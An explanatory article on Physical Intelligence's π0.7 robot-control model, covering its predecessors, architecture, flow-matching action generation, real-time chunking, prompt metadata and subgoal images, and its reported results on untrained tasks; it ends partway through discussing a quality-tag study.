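# π0.7: Physical Intelligence's Robot Model and the Tasks It Was Not Trained On

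## What is π0.7, and what did Physical Intelligence announce?

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robot arms. Its inputs are pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "fold the towel"; its output is a stream of movements for the joints and grippers. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, presented the model on 16 April 2026 as the newest in a series that began in 2024 with π0 (read "pi-zero"). In the company's tests π0.7 made espresso and folded laundry, which earlier models in the series could also do. The news lay in tasks for which the company had gathered no training data. One robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps, and a pair of heavy industrial arms folded shirts, although the company had recorded no laundry folding with those arms.

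### Why robots learned one task at a time

Most robots at work today do not learn. An arm on an assembly line makes the same weld in the same spot because an engineer programmed that motion, and Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) describes such machines as "narrow specialists". Programming works in a factory because the parts arrive in the same place every time, but no engineer can program a motion for every way a shirt might lie crumpled in a home.

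The usual way around this is imitation. A person steers the robot directly (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. Each recorded attempt at a task is called an episode. Engineers then train a neural network on many episodes until, given a new image, it produces roughly the movement the person would have made. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a weakness of this method. An early mistake puts the robot in a situation that few demonstrations cover, which makes further mistakes more likely.

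The supply of episodes is the larger obstacle. Language models train on text that people had already put on the web. No comparable stock of robot movements exists, so a team that wanted a new skill had to collect a large amount of data for it on the particular robot that would perform it. In 2024, Physical Intelligence used this argument to justify building one general model, which would need only a little data from each robot and application.

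The type of model that made this plausible dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes images and text and outputs robot movements, and it is usually built from a model already trained on pictures and text from the web. According to Lee, Google trained such a model further on more than 130,000 demonstrations, which workers had recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots. Given a camera image and a request, the trained model output a string of numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot carried it toward a photograph of the singer, who appeared nowhere in the robot data.

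### Compositional generalization

RT-2 had learned to pick things up and put them down from demonstrations, and it used web data to identify which photograph to aim for. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the new model, earlier VLAs could generalize about this far. They could reach for an object whose name was missing from the robot data, but they could not perform a new task. They often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless engineers fine-tuned them, meaning trained them further on data for one task.

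They lacked compositional generalization, the ability to do something new by combining parts learned separately. Physical Intelligence's web announcement, *π0.7* (2026), explains this ability using language models. A language model that can translate English into French and write JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data) can deliver its translation as JSON. The counterpart in robotics would be a robot that has opened drawers and handled vegetables, and can then load an unfamiliar kitchen appliance because the job involves similar motions.

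One attraction of a model that can recombine what it has learned is that it needs far fewer demonstrations. Suppose a robot's work consists of 20 motions applied to 50 kinds of object. That makes 1,000 pairings, and a household task strings several of them together. Nobody could record demonstrations of every possible sequence. Recording enough to cover each motion and each kind of object is feasible, though expensive, but it suffices only if the model can put the pieces together by itself.

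### The company and its earlier models

Physical Intelligence grew directly out of the Google work. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, was one of five roboticists who left Google to help found it. Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the podcast Automated that the company has seven founders. Its stated aim is a model that will "control any robot to do any task". In October 2026, it opened its latest models to outside developers through a hosted service, which Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes as a beta. Later that month, the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

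Each model in the series addressed a different shortcoming. π0, from October 2024, was trained on data from eight kinds of robot and served as a base for fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of new data were enough to adapt it to a variety of tasks. π0.5, from April 2025, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, though Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) states that the goal was to handle new settings, not to learn new skills.

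In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a version of its π0.6 model that improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), the training method more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Those gains came one task at a time, producing a set of specialist models, each further trained for a single job. In March 2026, the company added a memory system called MEM, which it credits with making tasks of more than ten minutes possible.

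π0.7 takes over the design of π0.6 and the memory of MEM, and the recordings of π\*0.6 at work form part of its training data. What none of the earlier models had shown was a robot carrying out a complicated task that nobody had set out to teach it.

### The April 2026 announcement

On 16 April the company published a paper, a web page and a collection of videos. All three present the same technical idea, a more detailed prompt. Earlier models in the series received a short description of the task. π0.7 is trained on prompts that can also include a description of the next step, pictures of how the scene should look when that step is done, and labels for how fast and how well the recorded robot performed. According to Ai and colleagues, the extra detail lets the model learn from much more varied data, including failed attempts, without copying the failures. They claim that the resulting model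 has four abilities.

π0.7 performs difficult tasks without being fine-tuned for each one. A single network operates an espresso machine, folds laundry, builds a cardboard box, peels vegetables and changes the bag in a trash can, and the paper reports that it roughly matches specialist models trained for the individual tasks. All of these tasks are in the training data, so the claim is about versatility rather than the ability to do new tasks. It is still a substantial claim, because the best results on any given task in this field have usually come from a model fine-tuned for it.

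π0.7 also follows instructions more reliably than its predecessors. The tests took place in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, and some instructions were deliberately worded in odd ways, such as a request to pick up the object one would use to eat soup.

Physical Intelligence also claims that π0.7 can transfer tasks between robots. Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its arms, grippers, cameras and placement, an embodiment. Cross-embodiment transfer means doing a task on one robot when the training data for that task came only from other robots. The main example is shirt folding, which the company describes as zero-shot, meaning attempted without training data for the task, or for that pairing of task and robot. The second sense applies here. The model had training data for shirt folding and for industrial arms of this kind, which the company had been using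 to collect data since π0, but none for folding shirts with those arms.

Finally, the paper claims that π0.7 can perform new tasks by recombining skills, as with the air fryer. The robot needed language coaching for long tasks like that one, in which a person gives spoken directions one step at a time while the robot acts. It managed shorter new tasks, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, from a plain instruction.

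The company describes its results inconsistently. Its web page promises a "step-change in generalization", then speaks of "first signs" of compositional generalization, "early signs" of the same thing applied to whole tasks, and "initial signs" of general capability. The paper reports "strong signs" from the same experiments. The success rates in the paper's closing discussion are a better guide than these phrases. They are often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A robot that fails at least one attempt in five is not ready to work unsupervised, but in several of these tests the company's earlier models could not have reached 60% on a task with no demonstrations.

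Physical Intelligence also reports that the shirt folding surprised its own staff. This is some evidence that nobody had deliberately trained the model to do it. The data may still have included something similar, which the researchers found hard to check in a dataset this large.

### The robots

The tests used four main kinds of robot. All have grippers with two parallel jaws, a forward-facing camera, and a camera on each wrist.

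- The mobile robots carry two arms, each with six independently moving joints, on a base that drives around a room. They have an extra camera facing backward.
- The static two-armed robot, which the company calls BiPi, has two lightweight six-jointed arms fixed at one edge of a table. A large share of the training data comes from arms of this type.
- A single-armed robot uses the same arm as BiPi. It appears in some of the tests of instruction following.
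- The two-armed UR5e system consists of two industrial arms, much heavier and longer than the others, which stand at the sides of the table. It is among the robots least represented in the training data.

The last of these is the hard case for transfer. People find the UR5e arms difficult to teleoperate because the arms are heavy and slow to start and stop, and their grippers are comparatively imprecise. The arms also reach in from the side, so they cannot approach a shirt at the angle that suits a small arm at the table's edge. A model that replayed the smaller robot's joint movements would miss the cloth. Another test, putting shirts into a grocery bag, used a single UR5e arm.

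### Success rate and task progress

The results use two scores, success rate and task progress, which can give quite different impressions of the same attempt. Success rate is the share of attempts that meet the full standard for the task. Task progress is the number of points earned across the task's stages, as a share of the maximum.

Slicing a zucchini, for instance, is worth three points in the scoring lists that Ai and colleagues append to their paper: one for picking up the knife correctly, one for cutting the whole zucchini into thin, even slices, and one for putting the knife back safely. A robot that handles the knife correctly but cuts the zucchini badly scores 67%. Shirt folding is worth up to six points, three of them for the quality of the finished fold, and only a full six counts as a success. A shirt with one slightly untidy fold can score 83% for progress and still count as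 a failure. On a task worth a single point, like the French press, the two measures are the same.

Average progress also leaves unclear how often the robot finished a task. Mean progress of 67% on the zucchini could come from a robot that does the job perfectly two times out of three and otherwise achieves nothing, or from one that never slices a zucchini properly. The paper gives success rates and throughput for the tasks carried over from π\*0.6, but task progress for the other dexterous tasks in the same comparison, including slicing and peeling. For those, the share of jobs the robot finished could be a good deal lower than the progress figure.

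## How does the model turn images and words into movement?

π0.7 works in cycles. On most of the robots, two or three times a second, a computer feeds the latest camera images, joint positions and instruction through the network and gets back a plan for the next second of movement. The robot starts on that plan and switches to a newer one before finishing it. The network has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they fall into two parts. A large vision-language model, the backbone, processes the images and text. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements.

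### The inputs

The model receives images from up to four cameras, resized to 448 by 448 pixels. Each camera supplies up to six frames, spaced one second apart. In the MEM memory system, the six frames are the current one and five past ones, so they reach back about five seconds.

The joint positions come next, for the present and for each past frame. π0.6 wrote them out as text, which would take up a lot of space with six sets. π0.7 instead multiplies each set by a learned matrix to turn it into a single token. A token is the unit of data the network handles, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or, here, the pose of a whole robot. The prompt supplies everything else, including the instruction and sometimes pictures of how the scene should soon look.

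The backbone is Gemma3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters. About 400 million of them belong to its vision encoder, which converts images into tokens. The backbone combines information across tokens through attention. For each token, it calculates how relevant the others are and mixes in their contents in proportion to that relevance. After many layers, the token for the word "spoon" can carry information about where the spoon lies on the table.

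### Compressing the past frames

Four cameras with six frames each produce 24 images. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) found that encoding every frame separately soon makes the model too slow for dexterous work, so its encoder combines information from the past frames with the current one.

An ordinary vision encoder splits an image into patches that attend to one another. MEM does the same within each frame, but in every fourth layer, each patch also attends to the patch at the same position in earlier frames. If the robot's arm now hides a cup that was visible three seconds ago, the patches showing the arm can pick up information about the cup from those earlier frames. Near the top of the encoder, MEM discards the past frames' tokens and passes on only the current frame's, so the backbone receives as many tokens for 24 images as it would for four.

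The encoder itself also has less to compute. With n patches per frame and K frames, attention between all patches in all frames takes n²K² comparisons, while MEM's split version takes Kn² + nK². For 1,000 patches and six frames, the split version makes about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million.

MEM adds no new parameters. It marks each frame's age with a fixed signal that is zero for the current frame, so before further training the encoder processes a single image exactly as Gemma3's does. Physical Intelligence could therefore start from Google's trained weights. It also left out the past frames in 30% of π0.7's training examples, which prepares the model to run without them.

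Five seconds is long enough for a robot to notice that a grasp has slipped, but not to remember whether the salt is already in the pot. Torne and colleagues therefore added a running text summary, which let their robots keep track of events for up to 15 minutes. When a model rather than a person chooses π0.7's next step, that model receives a list of the earlier step instructions.

A more recent approach, *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), skips the compression and feeds minutes of video directly to a vision-language model. It reports the best results to date on four memory benchmarks and argues that current models can process this much video fast enough for robot control. If that also holds for robots like these, MEM's encoder will turn out to be a temporary solution.

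### From noise to movement

RT-2 produced movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text, which is slow. π0-FAST, an earlier model of this type, takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, according to Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. In their tests, it took twice as long to clear a table as a model with an action expert.

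The action expert in π0.7 has 860 million parameters and generates 50 steps of movement at once, a sequence called an action chunk. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and a gripper on each, a step consists of 14 numbers, so a chunk has 700. The expert uses one token per step. These tokens attend to one another and to the backbone's internal activations, which is how the images and the instruction influence the movement.

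The simplest way to train such a network would be to have it output the recorded movement directly, but this goes wrong when people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, the path with the smallest average error goes through the middle and knocks the bottle over. The robot needs to choose one sensible path, which can go around either side.

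Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, can produce one. In training, a program takes a recorded chunk A and generates a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. It picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert receives the blend, the value of τ and the backbone's activations, and predicts the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

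loss = ‖v(A(τ), o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, and o is the observations and prompt. This is the simplest version of the method in Lipman, Havasi and colleagues' *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024). Some of Physical Intelligence's papers write the difference as ε − A, but with the update rule below, only A − ε leads to the recorded movement.

When the robot is working there is no recording to aim for. The expert starts from fresh noise and moves it in n small steps along the predicted direction:

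A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) · v(A(τ), o, τ)

π0.7 takes five such steps, known as denoising steps. Consider just one of the 700 numbers, and suppose that the right value is 0.8 and the noise happens to be −0.2. The direction is then 1.0, and each step adds a fifth of it: the value goes from −0.2 to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and finally 0.8.

Several steps are useful because pure noise is compatible with many recordings. If only one answer were possible, a single step would be enough. At the start, the best prediction is an average of all the ways around the bottle. After a step or two, the half-formed path leans to one side. The predictions then shift further toward that side, and the remaining steps complete a path there. Starting from different noise can produce a path around the other side.

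Nobody can calculate that average direction for real robot data, but Lipman, Chen and colleagues proved that training on one recording at a time pushes the network toward the same solution. They also found that training and generation were faster with straight routes from noise to data, like the blend above, than with the curved routes of earlier diffusion models.

The finished chunk contains target positions for either the joints or the grippers. If the targets are for the grippers, other software converts them into joint angles. A simple feedback controller then drives the motors toward each target in turn.

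### Training without damaging the backbone

Physical Intelligence gives the objective for the whole model as

maximize E[ log π(a | o, C) ]

where a is a recorded 50-step chunk, o the recent observations, C the prompt and E the average over the training data. In words, training should make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the cameras showed and what the prompt contained. Flow matching does not calculate this probability exactly, and its loss serves as an approximation.

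The formula doesn't specify which parameters each error should change. Training uses gradients, which give the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backbone starts with what it learned from images and text, but the action expert starts with random parameters. If the expert's gradients flow back into the backbone, they can overwrite useful knowledge before the expert has learned anything. Driess and colleagues found that models trained this way learned slowly and often ignored instructions. When they asked π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it grabbed a piece of trash instead.

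Freezing the backbone would prevent the damage, but models with a frozen backbone did very badly in the same experiments, with scores as low as 0%. An ordinary vision-language model isn't trained to represent a scene precisely enough for a gripper to act on it, so the backbone has to learn from robot data.

Knowledge insulation, the method that Driess and colleagues propose, teaches it separately. The action expert can use all of the backbone's activations, but the training software blocks its gradients from going back. Meanwhile, the backbone learns to predict the same recorded movements as a string of tokens, just as a language model learns to predict the next word. The combined loss is

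loss = −Σ log p(next token) + ‖v − (A − ε)‖²

The token part of this sum changes only the backbone, and the flow-matching part changes only the action expert.

Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) designed these tokens in *FAST*. A more obvious scheme would sort each joint's position into one of 256 bins and write one token per joint per step. The two-armed robot's chunk would then take 700 tokens, most of them nearly identical to the token for the same joint one step earlier. A network could score well by copying those earlier tokens and learn very little. Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they sampled the curve more finely, from 25 up to 800 steps, the errors grew until the network just repeated its first value.

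FAST compresses the movement before turning it into tokens.

1. A cosine transform, the technique behind JPEG images, rewrites each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves.
2. Rounding sets most of the fast waves to zero, because smooth movements contain little of them.
3. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to group letters into longer pieces, merges common combinations of the remaining numbers into single tokens.

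The slow waves come first in the string, so the network predicts the overall shape of a movement before its details. In the curve experiment, the errors stayed low at every sampling rate.

π0.7 uses FAST tokens only in training. On the robot, the backbone skips them and the action expert generates the movement. During training, a mask prevents the tokens and the action expert's inputs from attending to each other, since the expert could otherwise copy an answer that will be missing later.

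The method adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, but the model learns fast enough to more than make up for it. In the table-clearing test, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar performance. It is less clear how much of the improvement in following instructions comes from blocking the gradients. When Driess and colleagues mixed ordinary image and text data into the training, a version without the block also followed instructions well, although it completed less of the table-clearing task when they trained it on data from many robots. π0.7 both blocks the gradients and includes ordinary image and text data in its training.

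Some requests depend on knowledge that robot recordings do not contain. For example, picking out the object one would use to eat soup requires knowing what spoons are for, which Gemma3 learned from text and images. Driess and colleagues still call their model's instruction following "far from perfect". If the robot nearly always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the model can repeat it regardless of the instruction.

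### Moving while the network computes

The robot could stop and wait for each new chunk, as many earlier systems did, but this causes visible pauses between movements. It could also keep moving and switch as soon as the new chunk is ready, but then the two chunks may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is moving over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that would send it underneath. Switching halfway produces a violent jerk. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jerk but can steer the arm into the obstacle.

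Real-time chunking solves this problem by planning around the delay. If computing a new chunk takes d steps, the robot will carry out d more steps of the old chunk in the meantime. The method fixes those steps as the beginning of the new chunk and generates only the rest, much like filling in the missing part of a photograph, so that the movement continues smoothly.

Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with other methods in 480 trials on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking did not get worse, but stopping and waiting became steadily slower, and averaging made the arms shake so much that it triggered their safety stop. Even with the pauses subtracted, real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than stop-and-wait control, which suggests that its smoother movement led to fewer mistakes.

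This first version fitted the chunks together with extra calculations during each denoising step, which raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the version π0.7 uses, which needs no extra calculations when the robot runs. During training, the action expert receives the first d steps of the recorded chunk without noise and the remaining steps with noise. Only the noisy steps count toward the loss, so the expert learns to continue a movement that has already begun. Because the real delay varies, the training program picks d at random, from 0 to 12 steps for π0.7.

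On π0.6, the training-time version made espresso and built boxes about as well and as fast as the original, and it reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. It is less flexible because engineers must estimate the likely delays before training and the method fixes exactly d steps, whereas the original also gave some weight to later steps of the old chunk. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores this gradual transition while keeping the training-time approach.

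### Timing at 50 and 20 steps per second

On a single Nvidia H100, a data-center processor, the fastest variant of π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk, using three cameras and no past frames or subgoal images. With past frames and subgoal images, it takes up to 127 milliseconds. Most of the robots run at 50 steps per second, but the UR5e arms run at 20. At either speed, the robot starts computing a new chunk after every 15 or 25 steps.

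| | Most robots (50 Hz) | UR5e (20 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one step | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Length of a 50-step chunk | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| Time between computations (15 or 25 steps) | 0.3 or 0.5 s | 0.75 or 1.25 s |
| Steps that pass in 38 ms | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Steps that pass in 127 ms | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Longest delay simulated in training (12 steps) | 240 ms | 600 ms |

For example, a 50 Hz robot using the slowest variant of the model might start a new computation every 25 steps. One computation starts with the camera images received at step 0. The robot follows the old chunk for about six steps, then switches to the new one at step 6. The next computation starts at step 25, and the robot follows its current chunk through step 30 while it waits. It never executes the last 19 steps of that chunk.

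The 12 simulated steps leave a comfortable margin for network delay. Black, Galliker and Levine measured 10 to 20 milliseconds of extra delay when a robot connected to its processor over a local network, which is at most one step at 50 Hz. The subgoal image generator is much slower than π0.7, but it runs in the background, so the robot does not wait for it.

The robot takes longer to react than the model takes to compute. If a cup tips over just after the cameras deliver their images, the robot in the example above waits half a second for the next computation to start and another 127 milliseconds for the result, so it takes more than 0.6 seconds to respond. With the fastest variant and a new computation every 15 steps, the response takes about a third of a second. On the UR5e arms, it can take almost 1.4 seconds. These delays hardly matter for a shirt lying on a table, but they would for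 an object that rolls or falls.

### What changed since π0.6

Most of this design carries over from π0.6. According to the documentation of OpenTau, a software library with its own implementation of π0.6, the earlier model had the same Gemma3 backbone and an action expert of the same size, and it also used 448-pixel images and five denoising steps. The changes to the network in π0.7 are the MEM encoder, the compact joint-position tokens that came with it, and the ability to take subgoal images as input.

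Physical Intelligence writes in the paper that "We do not aim to propose a new architecture or model design", and presents its contribution as a way of training on more varied data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* also reports that the company considers the training recipe decisive. This is plausible because there were few changes to the network. But comparing π0.6 with π0.7 cannot confirm it, because the memory, the prompts and the training data all changed between the two models. Separating their effects requires training versions of π0.7 that each leave out one of these changes.

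## What does the prompt tell the robot besides the task?

Besides naming the task, π0.7's prompt describes how the robot in each training recording went about it and how well it did. One operator might fold a shirt in 40 seconds with square corners, another might take two minutes and drop a sleeve, and a robot running an earlier model might fail altogether. If all three recordings carried only the label "fold the shirt", the label wouldn't indicate which one the network should imitate.

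Physical Intelligence writes that a model trained on such a mixture without further labels would average the behaviors. This seems at odds with flow matching, since a model trained that way can learn to steer a robot around either side of a bottle without blending the two paths. But it can also learn the bad behaviors in the mixture. *MOSS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer flow-matching models, points out that random sampling largely determines which behavior the robot carries out. Such a model would therefore fold a shirt badly about as often as shirts are folded badly in its training data.

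Some averaging may happen anyway. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) drew many samples from flow-matching models in ambiguous situations, such as a position from which the robot could go around either side of a T-shaped block. The samples formed one cluster instead of two. Replacing the sampled movement with the mean of 64 samples lowered success in three simulated tasks by only two to four percentage points. Success would have dropped further if the mean fell between two separate paths. Each of these models had learned a single task, so π0.7 may behave differently. With or without averaging, a robot that cannot tell its recordings apart performs about as well as the typical recording, and each poor recording added to the data lowers its performance.

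### An example with numbers

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 recordings of a robot folding a shirt, and annotators gave 300 of them the top quality score. In each recording, the robot lifts the shirt either by the corners, which leads to a good fold 95% of the time, or by the middle, which leads to one 50% of the time.

| Recordings | Lifted by the corners | Lifted by the middle | Share by the corners |
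|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 5 | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Quality 1 to 4 | 210 | 490 | 30% |
| All | 480 | 520 | 48% |

A flow-matching model that is never given the score learns the proportions in the bottom row. It lifts the shirt by the corners 48% of the time and produces a good fold in about 72% of attempts (0.48 × 95% + 0.52 × 50%). A model that averaged the two grasps would reach for a spot between the corner and the middle, which might be worse than either.

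If the prompt includes the score during training and asks for quality 5 when the robot is working, the model follows the top row. It lifts by the corners 90% of the time and folds well in about 90% of attempts. Training on only the 300 best recordings would give the same figure here, but it would discard 700 recordings of how cloth behaves in a gripper.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Thirty of the best recordings used the worse grasp and succeeded anyway. A score given afterward reflects luck as well as skill, so asking the robot for quality 5 also brings out some of the worse habits that happened to work.

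### The fields of the prompt

The paper's sample prompt is for a robot that peels vegetables. It starts with the camera images and the subgoal images, which show how the scene should soon look. Six text fields follow.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | The whole job |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The next step |
| Speed | 8000 | Length of the recording in steps, in bins of 500 |
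| Quality | 5 | Score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot makes a mistake in this part of the recording |
| Control mode | joint | Whether the output gives positions for the joints or for the grippers |

**Subtask.** Physical Intelligence kept this field from π0.5. Annotators divide the recordings into segments and describe each one in detail. On a working robot, the text comes from either a person or a high-level policy, a second network with the same architecture as π0.7. π0.6 generated this text itself, less often than it generated movements. Language coaching is possible in π0.7 because the text comes from outside the model.

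The **speed** label gives the episode's length in steps, so a larger number means a slower robot. Software automatically counts the steps and rounds to the nearest 500, so "2000" covers 1,750 to 2,250 steps. At 50 steps per second, the sample's 8,000 steps take 160 seconds. On the UR5e arms, which run at 20 steps per second, they would take 400 seconds. Physical Intelligence notes that the label often reflects quality too, because faster episodes tend to contain fewer mistakes.

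People assign the **quality** score, and they may misjudge which demonstrations help a robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that the demonstrations people considered best did not always produce the most successful policy. In one of its tests, higher-quality demonstrations led to brittle strategies that failed when the robot acted on its own. That test was about choosing which recordings to train on. π0.7 trains on low-rated recordings too, but a request for quality 5 steers the robot toward imitating the high-rated ones, so a similar problem could arise.

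The **mistake** label applies to a segment of an episode rather than the whole episode. Annotators mark a segment if, for example, the robot fails to grasp an object or performs the wrong subtask. If a robot drops a peeler and then picks it up properly, the drop can be labeled "true" and the recovery "false", so the recovery remains a good example to learn from.

The **control mode**, given as "joint" or "ee", specifies whether the model should produce movement targets for the arm's joints or for its end effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. The training data contain both kinds. Physical Intelligence found no substantial difference in performance between the two modes on its earlier models, so its tests of transfer between robots use joint positions.

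The speed and quality fields describe the whole episode, but during training the network receives them with the first image. This gives it information about the future, for example that the episode will last 160 seconds and go well. The network can then learn which opening movements tend to lead to short, clean episodes and which to long, messy ones.

*π\*0.6* describes a model that used a simpler version of this idea. It received one extra line of text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". A separate network estimated how many steps remained until the robot would finish, and a movement counted as positive if the outcome beat the estimate by a large enough margin. In the first stage of training, the company set the margin so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive. Movements that a person made to correct the robot always counted as positive. This labeling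 was automatic, but it reduced everything about a movement to a single yes or no. π0.7's fields separate speed, quality and individual mistakes, but human annotators have to label two of the three.

### Subgoal images

Developers of image and video generators have found that more detailed prompts improve their results. Physical Intelligence thinks longer text is not enough for robots, because some of what matters is hard to put into words. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how the gripper should grasp the handle. It is also hard to describe exactly what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like, but a photograph can show it.

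π0.7 therefore accepts up to three subgoal images, one for the forward-facing camera and one for each wrist camera. The forward view is best for showing where the objects should end up, and the wrist views for showing how the gripper should hold them. The images pass through the same vision encoder as the camera images. Their tokens can attend to the current camera images, so the network can compare the scene as it is with the scene as it should become.

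In training, these subgoal pictures can come from later in the recording. A program takes the last frame of the current segment a quarter of the time, and otherwise picks a random moment within the next four seconds. The variety matters because a working robot may be a fraction of a second or several seconds away from its subgoal.

### Why training leaves parts out

π0.7 rarely sees the full prompt during training. A program deletes parts of it at random, a technique known as dropout.

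| Part of the prompt | How often training leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Subgoal images | 75% of examples |
| Subtask text, when subgoal images are present | 30% |
| All episode metadata (speed, quality and mistake) | 15% |
| Each metadata field separately | 5% |
| Control mode | Never |

If the deletions are independent, about 73% of examples (0.85 × 0.95³) include all three metadata fields, and about 81% include any given field.

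The subgoal images are absent so often because they make the training problem much easier. Given a picture of the present and one of the near future, the network only has to work out which movement leads from one to the other, a problem roboticists call inverse dynamics. Physical Intelligence found that the model trains significantly faster with the images, and limited them to 25% of the examples in each batch. A network that always had such a picture would have little need to learn what the words mean. Physical Intelligence also deletes the subtask text from some of the examples that have images, so the network must get the next step from the picture.

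Each deletion creates an example with a shorter prompt but the same recorded movement. When the quality field is missing, the network's best prediction is the mixture of behaviors that fits the rest of the prompt, which in the shirt example means lifting by the corners 48% of the time. When the field is present and set to 5, that figure rises to 90%. After enough examples, the network can handle prompts with or without the field, so a team can run π0.7 with whatever parts of the prompt it has. For instance, the team can switch off the subgoal images to save computing power without training a new model.

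The control mode is the exception, presumably because without it the network would not know what its output numbers are supposed to represent.

### Where a working robot gets its subgoal images

A working robot has no later frames to look up, so another network has to generate them. Physical Intelligence calls this network a "lightweight world model", though it has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7.

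The approach follows SuSIE, a system that Black, Nakamoto and colleagues at Berkeley, Stanford and Google DeepMind described in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023). They treated carrying out an instruction as editing a picture of the robot's workspace. If the instruction is to put the crayon in the bowl, the edited picture shows the crayon in the bowl. They started with InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, and trained it further on robot recordings and short clips of people handling objects.

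With this split, the image model can learn from videos of people, because it has to recognize a crayon and depict the result but doesn't have to control motors. The robot's policy only has to reach the nearby state shown in the picture, and in SuSIE it never received the instruction. Black and colleagues also considered generating a complete video of the task, as some earlier systems had done, but they found that open-source video models often produced physically inconsistent frames that confused the robot. A single picture of the next waypoint was easier to get right. In real-world tests, SuSIE outperformed RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2 trained on about ten times as much robot data.

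Physical Intelligence built π0.7 from BAGEL, a newer model that can interpret, edit and generate images. BAGEL has two halves of 7 billion parameters each, one for understanding and one for generating. Every camera image enters the network twice, through one encoder that captures what is in the picture and another that preserves its fine detail.

Each training example consists of three current camera images, the subtask instruction and the three images from the end of that subtask's segment. For "open the fridge door", the target images show the door open. The episode metadata are also an input, so the company can ask for images of how a high-quality episode would look. Training uses the same flow-matching loss as the action expert, applied to images instead of movements.

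Physical Intelligence trained the world model on only those robot recordings with particularly good labels, because it found that label quality, especially the precise start and end of each segment, had a large effect on the quality of the pictures. It added first-person videos of people doing tasks, as well as public image-editing and video datasets to help the model keep the general knowledge it was chosen for. The world model can learn from these sources what an unfamiliar appliance looks like when it is open, and pass this on to π0.7 in a picture.

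Generated pictures have flaws that real frames do not, such as a smeared edge or a gripper at an impossible angle. If π0.7 had trained only on real frames, it would have learned to rely on every detail. Physical Intelligence therefore also ran the world model on the training data and added examples with its pictures in place of the real future frames.

Generating a set of images takes 25 denoising steps, compared with five for a chunk of movement, and the network processes a sequence of nearly 10,000 tokens. The company splits the work across four H100 data-center processors, does the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers and uses a faster form of attention. A set then takes 1.25 seconds. π0.7 itself needs one H100, so adding the images raises the requirement to at least five. The images made a clear difference for unusual instructions and for shirt folding on the UR5e arms, but little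 difference for short new tasks.

### What the prompt contains when the robot is working

In Physical Intelligence's tests, the prompt always includes the control mode and the metadata. Quality is always 5 and mistake is always false. For speed, the company uses the 15th percentile of the lengths of the task's recorded episodes. With 200 recordings, this is roughly the length of the 30th shortest. Asking for the very shortest length would match almost no training examples, and those few might be unusual in other ways. For a task without recordings, someone has to choose the number another way.

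The quality and mistake fields never change on a working robot, so they carry no information about the situation. They are useful because they separated good behavior from bad during training, which lets them select good behavior at run time.

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* that asking for the best score does not always help. They trained three other VLAs on 5,000 simulated demonstrations and added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each instruction, modeled on π0.7's. They used software instead of annotators to score each demonstration by the share of its movements that made progress toward the goal. After fine-tuning the models on new tasks, they ran each model with and without a request for quality 5.

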